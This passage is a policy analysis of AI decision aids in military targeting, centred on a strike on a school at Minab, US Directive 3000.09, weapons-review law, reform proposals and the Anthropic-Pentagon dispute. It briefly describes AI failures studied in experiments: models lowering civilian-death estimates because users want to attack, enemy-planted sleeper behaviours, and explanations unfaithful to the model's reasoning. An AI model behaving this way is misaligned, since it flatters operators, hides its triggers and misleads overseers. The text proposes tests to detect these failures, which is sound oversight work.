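On the day the review came out, the US commander of the Iran war said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the platform could have helped to corroborate them. The review did not investigate Minab, so it cannot show that a full programme would have saved the school. Mapping civilians might have revealed the pupils, but this would have helped only if CENTCOM had acted on the map, and it was already ignoring warnings about old data.

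### Does human approval show control?

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, said that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. A Pentagon official told CNN that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully.

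The public record on Minab is consistent with this position. Keeping responsibility with people also gives commanders more reason to check the software, because they cannot blame it for their decisions. But if a person did approve the strike on the school, that approval did not protect the school. Witnesses at a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, argued more generally that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes the argument that "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

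A decision based on wrong intelligence is still a human decision, as the Pentagon could point out. But in that case, the statement that people decide establishes only who is responsible, not how often they catch mistakes. To show how often they do, the Pentagon would need review logs and tests with planted errors, the same evidence that could settle the dispute over Lavender.

War on the Rocks argues that no military can keep its current form of oversight at the speed of AI-assisted targeting. It proposes a second AI that continually challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could help with a long target list, but a second AI using the same outdated database would not have caught the error in the Minab entry.

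### Requirements for attacks on fixed targets

The simplest requirement is a limit on the age of the data. Suppose one military site in 200 becomes civilian each year. Of 1,000 targets that analysts last checked ten years ago, about 49 would now be civilian. If analysts had checked them all within the past year, at most about five would be civilian, and if they had checked within the past month, probably none would be. A force could therefore forbid attacks on a building unless an analyst has confirmed its use from evidence less than 30 days old. Thirty days is only an example, and the limit should be shorter where people are fleeing and may be sheltering in empty barracks.

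The date on each target entry must be the date of the evidence behind it. Staff reviewed the Minab site after 2019 without correcting the database, so a rule based on the date of the last review could have made an old label look new. Software should also block outdated targets instead of showing a warning that users can dismiss. A named commander could lift the block in an emergency, such as when a missile site is preparing to fire, but would have to record the reason. Inspectors could test the block by putting 100 expired entries into a training copy of the database.

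A no-strike list records protected places such as schools and hospitals. The list's compilers must use sources other than the target database, including school registers, public maps and websites, so that they can catch the database's errors. The software should compare the outlines of buildings rather than single map points, which are too imprecise when a school stands less than 100 metres from a base. If a building appears in both the no-strike list and the target database, nobody should attack it until an analyst has resolved the conflict. Inspectors could check the list against 500 known schools and hospitals and require it to include at least 495. Even a list that passed would be incomplete, since missing 1 per cent of schools in a country with 50,000 means missing 500.

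Independent confirmation should come from someone who has not seen the target's label. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. A second analyst could examine a current image without the label and record what the building appears to be. If the analyst writes "school" and the database lists it as "barracks", the target goes on hold. This will not work for buildings that look the same after their use changes, so the force needs another source for those, such as intercepted communications or people on the ground.

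Coordinates need a separate check. An expert told The National that AI models occasionally "flip a digit around". Changing the third decimal place of a latitude by one moves the aim point 111 metres, more than the distance between the base and the school. Nobody has reported that this happened at Minab, but an ordinary program can easily compare the coordinates in a strike order with those in the original record.

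Any analyst should also be able to put a target on hold from any system they use. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter asking Hegseth what formal procedures exist for reporting such concerns and for reviewing a target afterwards. A checkable rule would require the hold to reach the targeting database within an hour and stay there until someone other than the target's author answers it in writing.

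Workload limits have to reflect how long these checks take. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision. That assumes one officer approves every strike in turn, but several reviewers can work at once, and planners can check fixed targets before a war begins. If two analysts each spend 30 minutes on every target, 1,000 targets take 1,000 analyst-hours. A team of 100 analysts working ten hours each could finish in one day, and four analysts could finish in under a month.

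The pace of the war is therefore a poor excuse for leaving a building unchecked for years, though a better one for not checking targets that appear at the last minute. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, though it is unclear whether the school was among them. A force could limit each reviewer to the number of targets at which trained reviewers still find 95 per cent of planted errors, and postpone any target it cannot check in time. But a real missile site left out of the first wave may fire, so planners should check the most dangerous sites first.

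Finally, investigators must be able to reconstruct any strike. Each month, inspectors could pick 50 strikes at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Within 72 hours, a team that took no part in the strikes would have to produce the evidence behind each target, the software's output, every change people made, and the name of the person who approved the strike. CENTCOM would have failed this test for the strike that killed al-Rawi.

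## Legal rules and proposals for decision aids

Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons, so on the usual reading it falls outside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The laws of war still bind the officers who use it, but they do not specify how often such software may be wrong or what records a force must keep. Several proposals would add such rules. A lawsuit over Claude, the language model reportedly built into Maven, has tested whether a supplier can set its own limits.

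### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sorts weapons by what the operator does. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if an operator can watch and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

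All of these systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. The United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. That is a fair reason for a flexible policy, but an examiner cannot check whether judgment was "appropriate" until someone states how much time, information and accuracy a particular task needs.

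The directive also has more concrete requirements. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and give it controls that trained operators can understand. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not choose new targets. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include one for supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery firing automatically at missiles aimed at its own base would probably qualify.

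The directive's definition of a target group is ambiguous. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search for them one by one. A checkable rule would end the approval after a set number of minutes or once the tanks leave a marked area.

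### Why separate targeting software falls outside it

The directive covers some decision aids, because its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those whose software identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator or ranks them. It therefore covers the classifier that labels targets as hostile in Patriot, which is part of the weapon. The directive would not cover the same classifier if it ran on a computer at headquarters and an officer telephoned its results to the battery, because the classifier would no longer be part of a weapon system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object to this gap.

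The present scope still covers the missile, and an operator still selects the target, but missile tests show only whether the missile hits what the operator selected. The Tomahawks at Minab appear to have hit the selected target, but its entry was out of date, which no test of a Tomahawk would have revealed.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that "autonomous weapon system" should include software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the program that commands many drones. CSIS would count any agent that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Read literally, this definition excludes an aid whose every recommendation needs an officer's approval. Yet CSIS also writes that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within the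 directive, which would cover Maven. A drafter would have to choose between the two versions, and only the second would cover aids that need an officer's approval.

### Has the directive been replaced?

The 2023 revision changed little. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft identification experiments and was at the time the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the result an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

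A larger change may come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no update appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

The memorandum also requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust and controllable. Robustness includes performing adequately outside the intended operating conditions, which is the hardest claim in a safety case. But the memorandum sets no error rate for any of these requirements, and it creates no rights that anyone outside the government could enforce. Its section on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention civilians in war. The memorandum also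 rescinds the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security and the associated guidance, which included a list of prohibited uses.

The Pentagon changed its AI strategy in January 2026, declaring in a memo that it would become an "AI-first" force. That month, Hegseth also ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". These steps changed how fast the armed forces adopt AI and what limits suppliers may put in a contract, but they did not amend Directive 3000.09.

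The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter's prediction of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not include any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be accurate today, since the chapter is about the future, but outsiders cannot easily check because the latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

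The department's guidance on responsible AI covers decision aids, but weakly. Its six tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO asked officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or improve tactical decisions, how they applied the tenets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

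Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. Still, program staff should know before they write the contract whether a target aid will have monitoring, because monitoring depends on logs that engineers have to build in.

### Duties that apply whatever the software

Whoever approves an attack has three legal duties, and precaution is the most useful of them for judging how officers use a decision aid. It requires them to do everything "feasible", meaning practicable in the circumstances, and software can change what is practicable. If a program can compare a target with a school register in one second, a commander will find it hard to argue that there was no time to check. The same reasoning counts against an aid that produces more targets than staff can check, because a planned attack on a building can usually wait until staff have checked it.

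Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and did not try to prevent or punish them. But an officer who honestly believes an aid's wrong label usually lacks the intent that a war crime requires. A badly tested aid could therefore contribute to hundreds of deaths without anyone committing a crime, though the state may still owe compensation.

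Testing limits what commanders can claim not to have known. After a sample showed that one name in ten on Lavender's list was wrong, nobody who had seen the result could call the next such error unforeseeable. A cautious commander therefore has a reason not to measure error rates, so the order to measure them has to come from outside the unit.

### Is a decision aid a "means or method of warfare"?

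Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires states to determine whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It doesn't require them to publish their findings. The treaty binds Britain. The United States and Israel never joined it, although Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review new weapons.

Those who would exclude decision aids from mandatory reviews of means and methods of warfare rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. They argue that a list of targets only informs someone and doesn't cause harm as a missile does. They add that maps, binoculars and weather forecasts also influence attacks, and that lawyers could not keep up if they had to review all of them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the reviews to cover decision aids. The word "method" supports their position because it refers to how a force fights.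 An army that bombs the people a program lists has arguably adopted a method, even if the program is not a weapon.

A workable rule would require a review of software whose output nominates a particular person or object for attack, ranks such targets or estimates how many civilians an attack would kill. This rule would cover Maven but not weather forecasts.

Even so, a review could achieve little, because a weapon passes the traditional test if it can be used lawfully. A decision aid almost always can, since its user is free to reject the advice. Lavender might have passed if the army had presented it with a high threshold and half an hour of checking for each name. The reviewer would then have learned nothing about its use with a lower threshold and a 20-second check. Reviewers therefore have to approve a stated use, including the threshold, checking time and permitted targets, and the approval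 has to lapse when any of these changes.

How a program classifies its software already affects the legal review it receives. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on faster approval of counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the details they need, while equipment that doesn't count as a weapon, such as a passive sensor, does not need a lengthy review. A program with a classifier that labels drones as hostile could try to avoid a weapon review by presenting the classifier as part of a sensor. Ten days is long enough to read a complete test report but not to run tests that the developer left out.

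The memo also lets approvers grant interim approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. Commanders waiting for protection against drones have good reason to want these rules. Requiring signed explanations for approvals as well would keep the second rule from favouring approval. Some details may since have changed, because *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November.

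### What the proposals would require

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, address their proposals to the Pentagon. CSET addresses commanders, and the ICRC and the UN address governments. Congress can bind the Pentagon by law. The table includes only demands that concern decision aids.

| Source | What it would require | Who must act | How an inspector could check |
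|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | A named accountable person for each engagement, human review of every AI-generated target, readable records of the model's reasoning, legal review | The Pentagon, through the directive and its contracts | Compare logs with strikes and plant errors |
| CSET | Limits on time and place of use, operator examinations, unit certification, a Responsible AI officer, incident records | Commanders | Examination results, certificates and incident files |
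| CSIS | Treat software that selects and engages targets as a weapon | The Pentagon | Check which programs went through senior review |
| ICRC | Use AI to support human decisions on force, not to replace them | Governments | No agreed test |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Human responsibility, risk assessment, testing and training | Governments that endorsed it | Voluntary, with no inspections |

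Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose the most demanding rules on record-keeping. It is easy to check whether a log names an accountable person, but naming one does little by itself if the same colonel is listed for 1,000 targets. Their demand that operators "carefully" review each target at every stage needs a measure of care, such as the share of planted errors that operators catch. Such review is more practical than it may sound, because analysts can share the work and start before a planned attack.

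Records of reasoning are a harder requirement to meet, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want "faithful" traces. Testers could take 100 cases in which the model recommends attacking and names one intercepted call as decisive, and in which the other evidence is too thin to justify an attack. They could then remove the call and see how often the model still recommends attacking. If it does so in 60 of the cases, officers should not rely on its explanations.

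Rosen and Anderson-Samways are also unusual in covering failures that ordinary accuracy tests could miss. A model might learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, or give low estimates of civilian deaths because its users want to proceed. An enemy might plant a "sleeper" behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments, but not in fielded military aids. Testers can check for biased estimates of civilian deaths by giving the model the same house and evidence twice, once with a message that the commander is keen to attack. The message should not lower the estimate.

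CSET's proposal to place a Responsible AI officer in each unit is its least discussed but may be its most practical. The officer would report flaws and user mistakes to a higher authority, much as safety officers already report mishaps. This works only if the officer can report without the commander's permission, because many of the mistakes will be the commander's. It also requires enough staff to analyse the reports, and a central division of three people could not analyse many.

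Congress has already created a Pentagon team, under section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. In July 2026, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) described further efforts in the Senate to regulate and restrict military AI, and concluded that important gaps remained in protecting civilians. The Senate proposals have no legal force until Congress enacts them, most likely through the next annual defence bill. Congress appears not to have settled that bill by early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubtful support for one of the Pentagon's own requests, a new command for autonomous warfare.

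International efforts have focused on autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and for limits on the rest. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* sought a treaty by 2026, but Just Security reports that negotiators still disagree about definitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a decision aid whose recommendations a human approves.

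The texts that do cover decision aids are broad and weak. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. At the A Coruña summit in Spain, 35 of 85 participating governments endorsed a declaration that sets no limit on the error rate of decision aids. The United States and China did not endorse it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

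Suppliers can also try to limit how armed forces use their software. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Hegseth met the company's chief executive on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

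The Pentagon argues that law and the chain of command should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company should not have a veto. It also argues that a model that refuses a task during an operation could get people killed. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reports two incidents offered as evidence. In one, researchers at a government agency put questions to Claude and it declined to answer them. In the other, Anthropic objected that a possible Pentagon operation would breach the company's terms.

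Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell its product for certain purposes, and that open disagreement over a contract is different from sabotage. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also says that Hegseth skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond.

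In August a federal court in California found the designation unlawful under a statute that requires a bad motive. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a different statute, a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that this law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent. The appeals court's ruling applies only to Pentagon work.

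On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The petition was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

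For now, a supplier's terms can restrict military use only while the military prefers the restricted product to an unrestricted one. NSPM-11 weakens suppliers further by requiring safeguards to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing AI systems that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, a provision that Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations links to the Anthropic dispute. Government control over changes is a sound safety rule because any update could introduce new errors. A ban on withdrawing a system without approval is riskier if the supplier is the first to discover a dangerous fault. The contract could require the supplier to report the fault within hours and the Pentagon to answer in writing.

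A victory for Anthropic would not settle much about decision aids. Its prohibition concerned autonomous warfare, so it would not obviously stop Claude from ranking targets for an officer to approve, as Claude reportedly did in Iran. "Any lawful use" has a different weakness, because a use can be lawful even if nobody has tested it. A contract could allow every lawful use and still require the supplier to list the tasks it has tested, and the Pentagon to test any others before units rely on the aid for them.

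### Four positions and the facts they depend on

Existing law may already be enough. The duty to verify a target applied to the school at Minab as fully as a new rule would have, and the staff who ignored alerts about old data could have ignored a new directive too. Law that binds people rather than programs also doesn't go out of date when the software changes. This argument depends on violations coming to light and leading to consequences. Airwars found no examination of targeting technology in hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, and the Pentagon has withheld its report on Minab. The argument would be much stronger if investigators routinely had logs and published their findings.

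Supporters of a wider weapons directive can point to procedures the Pentagon already knows how to run. Senior review before fielding would force program managers to state an aid's error rates and permitted uses while they can still change the design. Rosen and Anderson-Samways favour this route, and so does CSIS, but mainly because it wants the United States to field autonomous systems faster. Supporters and opponents disagree about how many dangerous faults a review would catch that ordinary testing misses, and how much delay it would cause. If 50 aids needed a new review after every monthly update, officials would face 600 reviews a year. Reviewing only new uses and updates that worsen a measured error rate would reduce that number, but nobody has published a trial of either scheme.

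A third view is that certain judgments should be reserved for people. Software can estimate that an attack will kill six civilians, but whether six deaths are excessive depends on how one values the military gain, and training labels cannot settle that. Someone must also be answerable for the choice. The ICRC's position is close to this view, which has wide support in the case of nuclear weapons. How officers use the estimates in practice is uncertain. If they approve almost every attack below a preset limit, whoever set the limit is making the judgment, and the rule should allow only a named commander to set it. Experiments could compare officers who are simply shown the estimate with officers who write down how many deaths they would accept before seeing it.

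The last position is to prohibit some uses, such as scoring a whole population to decide whom to attack. A ban avoids arguments about error rates, which no outsider can measure during a war. Inspectors with access could also check whether such a program exists more easily than they could check how carefully officers use it. Opponents answer that without the software analysts would rely on worse guesses. Both sides could be right, because a program can be more accurate for each name and still wrongly list more people. Suppose analysts working alone list 1,000 people and are wrong about 15 per cent, while a program lists 37,000 and is wrong about 10 per cent. The program wrongly lists 3,700 people instead of 150, but it also finds about 32,000 more fighters, some of whom would otherwise have killed someone. Whether a ban saves lives therefore depends on how dangerous those extra fighters are,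 how many people die in attacks on the list, and whether the army would keep to the shorter list if it lost the program.
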